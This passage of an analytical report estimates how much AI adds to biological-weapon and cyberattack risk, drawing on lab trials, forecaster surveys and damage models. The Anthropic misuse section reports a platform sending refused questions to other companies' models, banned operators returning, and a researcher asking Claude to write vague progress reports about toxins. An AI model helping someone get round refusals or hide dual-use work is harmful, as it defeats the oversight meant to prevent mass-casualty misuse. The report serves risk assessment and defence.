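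The team could also have avoided the work, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox. One co-author said he would not have been interested in making the virus had he known he could get a sample. Synthesis takes more work than getting an available sample. It matters much more for smallpox, because hardly anyone can get a natural sample of that virus.

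### Why governments struggled too

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found from the history of the American and Soviet programmes that the right information and expertise did not guarantee success, even for governments. A government should find this work much easier than a cult does, because it can build its own laboratories and has no police to fear.

She developed the argument in a book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, based on interviews with former weapons scientists from both countries. She argues that living organisms are sensitive to handling and often behave unpredictably, so workers need tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. Much of that knowledge belongs to teams, because one person knows how to grow an organism, another knows how to process it, and they have learned to work together. A programme can therefore lose this knowledge when people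 leave or when managers keep groups apart. One reader's *Book review* concludes that an organisation will never solve new problems if it cannot solve those its field has already solved.

Management therefore matters as much as talent. A contributor to a roundtable on the book by ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, lists the factors Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines. Internal factors include whether managers rule by trust or fear and whether specialists understand each other's technical language. External factors include foreign help, money and the priority political leaders give the work. In the Soviet case, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy.

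NCEEER's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, about a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly argues that a militarily useful biological weapon takes more than "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because much of the necessary skill lies in the accumulated experience of the people who worked there. If so, a terrorist group that hired one former Soviet scientist would get only part of the old team's ability.

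The argument has two weaknesses. First, almost any failure can be blamed on bad management afterwards, and a programme that succeeded under a tyrant would count against the theory only if someone had said beforehand how tyrannical a government must be for its programme to fail. The Soviet Union did make biological weapons, so these obstacles only delayed and limited its programme. Second, armies want weapons they can store for years and rely on in battle, while a group that wants to frighten people needs much less. The difficulties of state programmes may therefore make terrorism look harder than it is.

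### What ran short

Money was seldom the main constraint in biology. Aum had plenty, and many small businesses could have afforded the horsepox team's DNA. Money matters more for nuclear weapons because making the fissile material requires expensive factories, though even a rich terrorist group could not build a plutonium plant unnoticed. Basic information was also fairly easy to find. The Livermore physicists found enough in libraries to produce a bomb design, and a disciple could immediately tell Asahara which poison was the most potent.

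The scarcest resource in biological weapons programmes was people who had done similar work before. In the best-known biological attack since Aum's, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. That scientist already had access to dangerous material and years of practice with it, both of which Aum lacked.

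Secrecy made most of these shortages worse, so it lowered the chances of success at many steps rather than adding one separate barrier. The horsepox team, by contrast, worked openly. It ordered its DNA from a company, had its institution's approval and asked four Canadian government agencies to review the paper. A secret group of the same ability would probably have needed more than the six months and $100,000 this team needed.

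### A short and biased record

People have used this history to support confident forecasts in both directions. In 2008, a US commission predicted that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack took place in that time. Adalja (2015) recalls the forecast in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, which challenges the view that such weapons are easy to make. Adalja had often given lectures along the same lines as the commission.

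The failures are too few to show that an attack is very unlikely to succeed. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the 2001 letters. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten groups had tried and all had failed. Even if each had a 26% chance of success, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty:

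0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

The known cases are also a biased sample, because governments hide their successful weapons programmes. According to a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for the Arms Control Association, outsiders knew very little about the American and Soviet programmes between 1972 and 1989, when the first Soviet biological weapons scientist defected to Britain. A study of the barriers to state programmes written in 1988 would have missed much of the evidence.

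The record of terrorist programmes probably has the opposite bias, making success look more common than it is, because failed attacks are less likely than successful ones to become public. When Aum sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the subway. If that attack had failed too, the biological programme might still be unknown. Other programmes may have failed without being discovered.

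Past barriers also hold only while laws, tools and services stay the same, and some have risen. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the Japanese police had evidence that Aum was making chemical weapons but could not prosecute because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Many countries now control dangerous pathogens, and companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders against lists of them.

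Noyce and Evans calculated in 2018 that the price of making genes had dropped about 250-fold in ten years, but cheaper DNA does not make the labour cheaper. Suppose a project spends $100,000 on DNA and $400,000 on staff and laboratories. Another 250-fold drop would cut the DNA bill to $400 but the total by only a fifth, from $500,000 to $400,400. A company that sold the skilled work as a service would change the total much more, and so would an AI system that could replace some of the experience, if any can.

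## What AI adds to biological threats

Past biological programmes were mainly short of people with experience of similar work, so AI adds most if it can replace some of that experience. How much it can replace depends on the kind of work. An attacker has to find information, plan the work and carry it out by hand in a laboratory. Someone who wants a weapon without precedent also has to invent it. Researchers have measured AI's help with information and planning many times, but have run only one large trial of hands-on work. Much less is known about AI's help with invention.

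### Finding information and planning

Early studies found little benefit to attackers from AI. In 2024, RAND had small teams plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. That year, OpenAI also tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on the steps of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, gains small enough to be due to chance. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

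By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a high score does not show how much of that ability a beginner could use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested how much large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help novices with biology work that can be done entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with several mid-2025 models, others with only the ordinary internet. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%.

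The study reports this as "4.16 times more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure. It is actually a ratio of odds:

odds = chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong one

A 5% chance means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.219, or a chance of about 18%. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, which is still a large effect.

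On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favor the novices. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with AI scored 25.3%.

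AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI did not help because nobody had to search for it. If so, a good part of the gain from AI on other tasks may come from helping novices find information. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the problem's instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

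### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of hands-on work, a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked their access to AI tools, including the AI answers in search results.

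Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it without human help, and they could try as often as they liked. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

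| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The first row gives the trial's main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. It shows no benefit from AI, but the AI group would have come out ahead if two more of its members had succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters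 and with models more than doubling them.

To get more out of the data, the researchers combined the core tasks with two simpler ones in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success, though the estimated probability that it helped is about 85%. A fivefold improvement looks very unlikely, but a twofold one is quite possible. The researchers added this analysis afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison they had planned.

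Other results also suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is about as strong a conclusion as the data support.

The 1.4-fold estimate is for one task. The same statistical model estimates a gain of only 1.32-fold for the whole core workflow, so there is little sign here that small gains multiply across tasks, as they can over a long attack.

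The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the tasks were separate, and nobody had to hide. It was harder in other ways. Participants could not study at home or ask anyone a question, even on an internet forum, and they had only 156 hours, whereas a determined attacker could spend years.

The result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

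| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions, even for the group without AI. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for beginners. But there were only 17 virologists, so their median is a rough figure.

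### Wrong advice

Some people took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge is the real barrier, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamines the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models to find out which explanation was right. The reanalysis was a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

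They looked closely at the DNA task because part of it needs no laboratory. Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them, which a good model should be able to help with. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials but only 12 of them completed the task, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

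| Stage of the DNA task, AI group | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Made the right design choices in their last attempt | 29 | 48% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 41% |

The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, not 21%. Suppose better advice had led all 60 people to the right design, and 41% of them had then succeeded:

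60 × 0.41 ≈ 25

That would have doubled the group's success rate, from 16% to about 32%, with no improvement in anyone's hands-on skill. This estimate is probably a little high, because people who chose badly may also have been worse at the laboratory work. Even on this assumption, 35 of the 60 would have failed, so lack of skill limited success as well as bad advice.

Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often gave wrong answers about this task. It was the only one of the five tasks where the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group. An expert might have spotted the errors, but a novice can't easily tell a confident wrong answer from a right one.

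SecureBio's Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect a new trial to find more uplift. That prediction is reasonable but seems untested, as no newer trial of novices doing hands-on work appears to have come out by early December 2026. Before the reanalysis, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If better advice doubled success at the DNA task and changed nothing else, the 2026 figure could already be about 10%.

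### How long laboratory skill takes to learn

An attacker with better advice would still have to do the hands-on work, and people disagree strongly about how much of an obstacle that is. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching others and then failing many times under supervision. If that is right, even a chatbot that writes perfect instructions would not help much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of the state weapons programmes supports this view.

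*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, 2026) objects that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty.

| Skill | Time a novice needs, according to SecureBio |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
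| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Many people have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter a competition to engineer new biological systems.

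The Active Site trial partly supports each side. More than half of the group without AI learned cell culture within 156 hours and with no teacher, although the researchers had expected it to be difficult because it depends on tacit skills. But learning one technique is much easier than completing a series of them, and about 93% of that group did not finish the three core tasks. A secret attacker also lacks the teachers and classmates that students have. Even after years, Aum Shinrikyo could not keep other bacteria out of its tanks, although SecureBio thinks people can learn to recognise common failures of this kind within months.

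The disagreement is mostly about whether the simplest dangerous route needs only basic skills. Outsiders can hardly check this because publishing the route would be irresponsible.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, agree with SecureBio and warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This is good evidence that a motivated person can teach himself difficult practical work, but it is weaker evidence about biology, because Aum's experience suggests that chemistry depends less on practice than biology does.

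AI could convey some tacit knowledge, for example by judging from a photograph whether cells in a culture are healthy. Few novices in the trial made much use of this ability, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Videos show what a technique should look like, but they are part of the baseline because people can watch them without AI. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so telling novices to ask more questions might not help.

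Machines might eventually do the hands-on work instead. In *LabApprentice* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots, but people designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments. Its users need less practical skill than in a normal laboratory, but people built it, prepared and restocked its chemicals, and fixed some of its breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. An attacker would need to own such a laboratory or deceive the people who run it.

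### Novices and experts

Most of the argument about tacit knowledge concerns novices, but some people think help for experts matters more and will come sooner. An expert knows what to ask and can often tell when an answer is wrong. The best-known biological attackers, Aum's virologist and the army scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had training. A company that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards may therefore act long after AI has become useful to trained people.

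The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in a million would attempt a single mass-casualty biological attack.

| Group | People | Willing attackers | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biology training | 500 million | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |
| Some biology training | 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
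| Specialists | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.01 |

If AI doubled everyone's chance of success, it would add 0.005 expected successes among people with no training and 0.02 among the two trained groups combined. A modest improvement therefore matters more for trained people. But if AI made untrained people as capable as those with some training, their expected successes would rise from 0.005 to 0.5, twenty times the original total for all three groups. Perfect help for specialists could add only 0.09, because there are few of them and they already have a fair chance of success.

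On these figures, a 1.4-fold improvement for novices hardly matters, but a hundredfold improvement would matter more than anything else. The trial's results make it extremely unlikely that mid-2025 models give novices a hundredfold improvement, but they provide much less evidence about people with some training.

The middle group, experts in neighbouring fields, deserves more attention than it gets. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI may help these experts fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Aum's virologist, who was trying to grow bacteria, might have needed help filling such gaps.

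Evidence about trained people comes almost entirely from planning exercises. In one that Anthropic ran in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory. The trial author writing for METR explains that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ so much that a fair comparison would need many of them, or would need to test each person both with and without AI.

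### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company withholds the scientists' names, countries and institutions, and does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. When Claude refused, the platform sent sensitive questions to other companies' models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

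A second researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models. The company judges that its weakest models mostly helped with clerical data analysis, ideas and study design.

In the third case, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application, in about an hour, on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The classifiers let the work through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

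The last two researchers worked on toxins. One built a catalogue of them and a system for generating improved versions, with the stated aim of finding new medicines. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were. The classifiers mostly let this work continue, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

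All five people were already trained for this kind of work, so AI did not give them new access to it. AI saved them time on writing and analysis, and sometimes helped with the research itself. Anthropic does not regard the cases as evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

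These cases can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping people from using its models through unauthorised resellers. Still, the cases suggest that scientists would go to this much trouble to get access, which a trial with volunteers could not have shown.

The safeguards seem to have become stricter since 2025. Nearly 90% of the AI users in the computer-only study gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reports that when Turner tried to use Claude agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research, nearly every model refused at some point, and he finished the job by hand. Refusals can therefore stop a biosecurity researcher, but a determined user can send the same question to another company's model.

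### Inventing something new

The toxin cases come closest to novel means, but Anthropic does not report that anyone made the redesigned molecules or showed that they worked. The best evidence that AI can invent something that works comes from viruses that infect bacteria. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI-designed versions worked in the laboratory and outperformed the best natural ones. He calls this going beyond nature in a "very narrow subdomain of biology".

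The result is much weaker evidence that AI could design a virus capable of causing a pandemic, because researchers can quickly test a bacteria-infecting virus in a dish but cannot ethically test how a new human virus spreads between people.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project, from scientific reasoning and planning to automated experiments and repeated improvement. This could give more people access to the tools and let experts try more designs.

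The Belfer Center says a "biological zero-day attack" by one person with minimal training is "closer than policymakers assume". But such an attack would combine new access with novel means, and in the Active Site trial, only about 5% of novices with AI completed even a series of established laboratory tasks. Expert teams may be nearer to novel means because they already have the practical skills and could gain more from a new design.

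### From test scores to risk

A company usually has to judge a new model from test scores, because a laboratory trial takes months. Turner's review examines what those tests measure and how far they are from an estimate of real-world risk. Results at a computer and in a laboratory can differ widely, even when both studies are good. Models from the same period more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer tasks in one study but had no clear effect on whether novices completed the laboratory work in another.

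Many tasks in these tests also no longer give useful information about what newer models can do, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026). Recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks, so a model can improve in a worrying way while its average score barely changes.

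Forecasters have tried to estimate risk from both kinds of result. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry and colleagues' forecasters initially estimated a similar 0.3% risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. After they learned the result of the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

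The experts also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people with AI succeeded and 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift would raise their median estimate only to 0.7%. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than fivefold, because the estimate includes laboratory accidents and novices are only some of the people who could cause an outbreak. None of these estimates is based on a record of past AI-assisted outbreaks, so they are better evidence of how experts reason than of the true risk.

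More trials would help check whether test scores still predict what people can do, and the METR post suggests running them about twice a year. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the cost of one leading set of biology tests, and the post describes a shortage of people who can run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. Companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was under way, so even results from a trial every six months would usually be about models that newer ones had already overtaken.

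## Two models that turn AI hacking ability into expected damage

Forecasts of AI-assisted outbreaks have hardly any past cases to build on. Cyberattacks are much more common, and some victims publish what they lost, so researchers have tried to estimate how many dollars of damage a given improvement in AI would add. The calculation is the same multiplication as before, except that it now separates the people who could attack from those who want to:

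expected yearly damage = capable actors × share willing × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

AI can increase the number of capable actors, how many attacks they attempt, their chance of success and the damage they do. It has the least direct effect on willingness to attack, which depends on motives and the fear of getting caught, although more people may be willing if attacks are easier.

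Analysts have to avoid counting the same help from AI twice. If they classify a hacker without an exploit as incapable, an AI that writes the exploit adds one capable actor. They should not also raise the chance of success because of that exploit.

### What the leaked exploits show

Halstead and Righetti apply this reasoning to one kind of attack, a worm that wipes or encrypts data on many computers. They think the bottleneck is what they call an elite exploit, which works on software running on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker extensive remote control, and does not need the victim to click on anything.

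Their main evidence is the leak of the NSA's exploits in April 2017. WannaCry appeared 28 days later and NotPetya 74 days later, and they are the only major worms since 2009 in the best available dataset. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, the exploit that both worms used. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it cost between about $200,000 and $900,000. Programs that encrypt or wipe a victim's files, like those in the two worms, now sell for about $1,000.

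Even if Russia had its own exploits, using one in a worm would have revealed it to defenders, whereas the leaked ones were about to become useless anyway. Elite exploits therefore seem scarce even for states.

The leak also provides some evidence against the theory. Anyone could download the exploits, yet no lone hacker or criminal gang used them to build a worm as damaging as WannaCry, which North Korea built with code full of mistakes. Hackers and gangs had only a few months before most computers received the security update, so they might have succeeded with more time. One unidentified developer released a worm a month after the leak that used seven of the NSA's tools, but it did no damage to the computers it infected. The leak is therefore good evidence that hardly anyone could build such a worm without an elite exploit, but much weaker evidence that having the exploit is enough for an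 amateur to build one.

### What a worm costs

The estimates of $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya are less precise than they appear. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. The study added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. It then compared firms that traded with those companies to similar firms that did not, and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. Together, these losses are about $12 billion in 2026 dollars.

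That estimate could be too high, because some of the lost sales probably went to competitors. It could also be too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian companies, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Estimates for WannaCry range from $1 billion to $4 billion, and the lower figure is extrapolated from English hospitals' losses to the whole world.

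Both worms could have done much more damage. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, and a researcher stopped most of WannaCry after seven hours by triggering an off switch in its code. Until then, the number of infected computers had doubled about every 1.2 hours. Another 12 hours at that rate would have raised the number from 230,000 to about 250 million, and if the cost per computer had stayed the same, the damage would have reached $2.2 trillion.

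Halstead and Righetti think this is far too high because a worm runs out of vulnerable computers, defenders disconnect their networks, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its machines fail. They conclude that a worst-case version in 2017 would have caused around $100 billion of damage. For a worm today, they use an upper limit of $150 billion, based on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's. Their lower limit is $10 billion in one part of the study and $1 billion in another, so the damage term alone is uncertain by a factor of at least 15.

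### Who could release one

The next step is to estimate who could and would release such a worm. The table gives Halstead and Righetti's median estimates for one year without further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Actor | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one in the tier is willing | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
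| Hobbyist | About 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Lone professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State with a hundred-person team | 33% | About 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State with a thousand-person team | 95% | About 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The model has no separate term for the number of actors. That number affects the result only through willingness, because a tier of 50,000 people almost certainly contains someone who wants to cause destruction. Halstead and Righetti say a separate term might, in retrospect, have been better. They also assume that everyone in a tier is equally capable.

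To combine the tiers, they calculate the chance that none of them attacks and subtract it from 1:

chance of at least one worm = 1 − (1 − 0.00007) × (1 − 0.0008) × (1 − 0.013) × (1 − 0.029) ≈ 4.2%

At $10 billion per worm, the expected damage is about $420 million a year, nearly all of it from states. Halstead and Righetti ran simulations with ranges instead of single figures, so their published results differ. The simple version makes it easier to see what AI would change.

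They next imagine that a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI enables 25% of lone professionals to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. They also assume that anyone can download the AI and it has no safeguards. If the 0.1% in the table becomes 25% and everything else stays the same, the lone professionals' chance of an attack rises to 1.7% and the overall chance to 5.8%. That adds only about $160 million a year in expected damage.

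Once AI supplies the exploit, building the rest of the worm becomes the bottleneck for lone hackers. If AI did that too, their chance would be 21% and the overall chance about 25%, which would add $2 billion a year in expected damage. Halstead and Righetti expect that an AI good at writing exploits would probably help with the rest of the worm, since both depend on general programming ability. Their full model, in which AI also helps the other tiers, adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

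### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. The first wave had 21 respondents and the second had 17, of whom only four were experts. Respondents mostly agreed that exploits are much harder to develop than the rest of the worm, but they disagreed about who would release a worm.

| At least one actor is willing | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
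|---|---|---|---|
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State with a hundred-person team | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State with a thousand-person team | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The same calculation gives a 38% yearly chance of a worm using the experts' median estimates and 26% using the superforecasters', compared with 4.2% for Halstead and Righetti. There were two major data-damaging worms between 2009 and 2025, or about 13% a year, which is between Halstead and Righetti's figure and the other two. The 4.2% may be too low partly because the table counts only attackers who write their own exploits, while both of those worms used stolen ones.

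Survey respondents also directly estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. The assumed AI help for lone professionals roughly tripled the median estimate in both groups, from about 12% to 41% among experts and from about 5% to 15% among superforecasters.

The median expert expected all such worms together to cause $15 billion of damage in a year without the AI and $67 billion with it. The superforecasters' figures were $10 billion and $33 billion. Real worms have caused about $1 billion of damage a year on average since 2009. Even the forecasts without AI are 10 to 15 times that, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. Small probabilities of enormous disasters explain part of the excess. Both groups gave about a 0.1% chance to damage of between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which by itself adds between $1 billion and $10 billion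 to the expected total. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but choosing one over the other changes the expected total by $0.9 billion to $9 billion.

The median expert expected AI to give lone professionals this much help by 2031, and the median superforecaster by 2029, according to the study's summary (the main text gives 2032 and 2030). Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They finished the survey in January 2026, when AI was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. A few months later, Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be much better at writing exploits. They think nobody can rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would already give this much help.

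### A ransomware attack from start to finish

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by hobbyists to spying by the most capable states. SaferAI again led the work. Their most fully developed model is of a ransomware attack. In it, a team of about ten experienced hackers breaks into a small company through its internet-facing software, copies its data and encrypts its computers, then demands money both to unlock the computers and to keep the data private.

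Murray and colleagues built the model in five steps:

1. They estimated the number of such teams, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage per success in a world where attackers got little or no benefit from AI. The figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and an outside expert reviewed them.
2. They split the attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It has 14 broad categories, such as getting in, gaining more control over a computer and moving to others on the network. They kept only the categories in which failure would stop the attack.
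3. They matched each quantity to one of two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. They ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty.
4. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a certain difficulty. The experts answered separately, discussed their reasons and then answered again, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Each had to make about 50 estimates.
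5. They combined the answers by simulation, using one expert's figures at a time, so that the result would reflect the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements.

In an invented example, a team without AI has a 30% chance of getting into a company, then a 50% chance of gaining enough control, a 50% chance of spreading through the network and an 80% chance of encrypting the files. Its overall chance of success is 6%. The experts think an AI that can do test tasks of medium difficulty would raise the chance of getting in to 40% and the chance of gaining enough control to 60%, which brings the overall chance to 9.6%. They also expect slightly more teams, attempts and damage.

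| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 25 | 1.25-fold |
| Attempts per team each year | 40 | 50 | 1.25-fold |
| Chance of success | 6% | 9.6% | 1.6-fold |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2-fold |
| Expected yearly damage | $24 million | $72 million | 3-fold |

Four modest increases triple the damage. To find how much each one contributes, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

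share of the increase due to the chance of success = log 1.6 ÷ log 3 ≈ 43%

The number of teams and the number of attempts each account for about 20% of the increase, and the damage per success accounts for the remaining 17%. A company that tested only whether AI improved the chance of success would miss more than half of it.

### Where AI helped and where it got in the way

In the real results, no single term was the main cause of the increase across all nine models. The number of attempts was not the biggest contributor in any of them, partly because attackers who strike more often attract more police attention and need more infrastructure.

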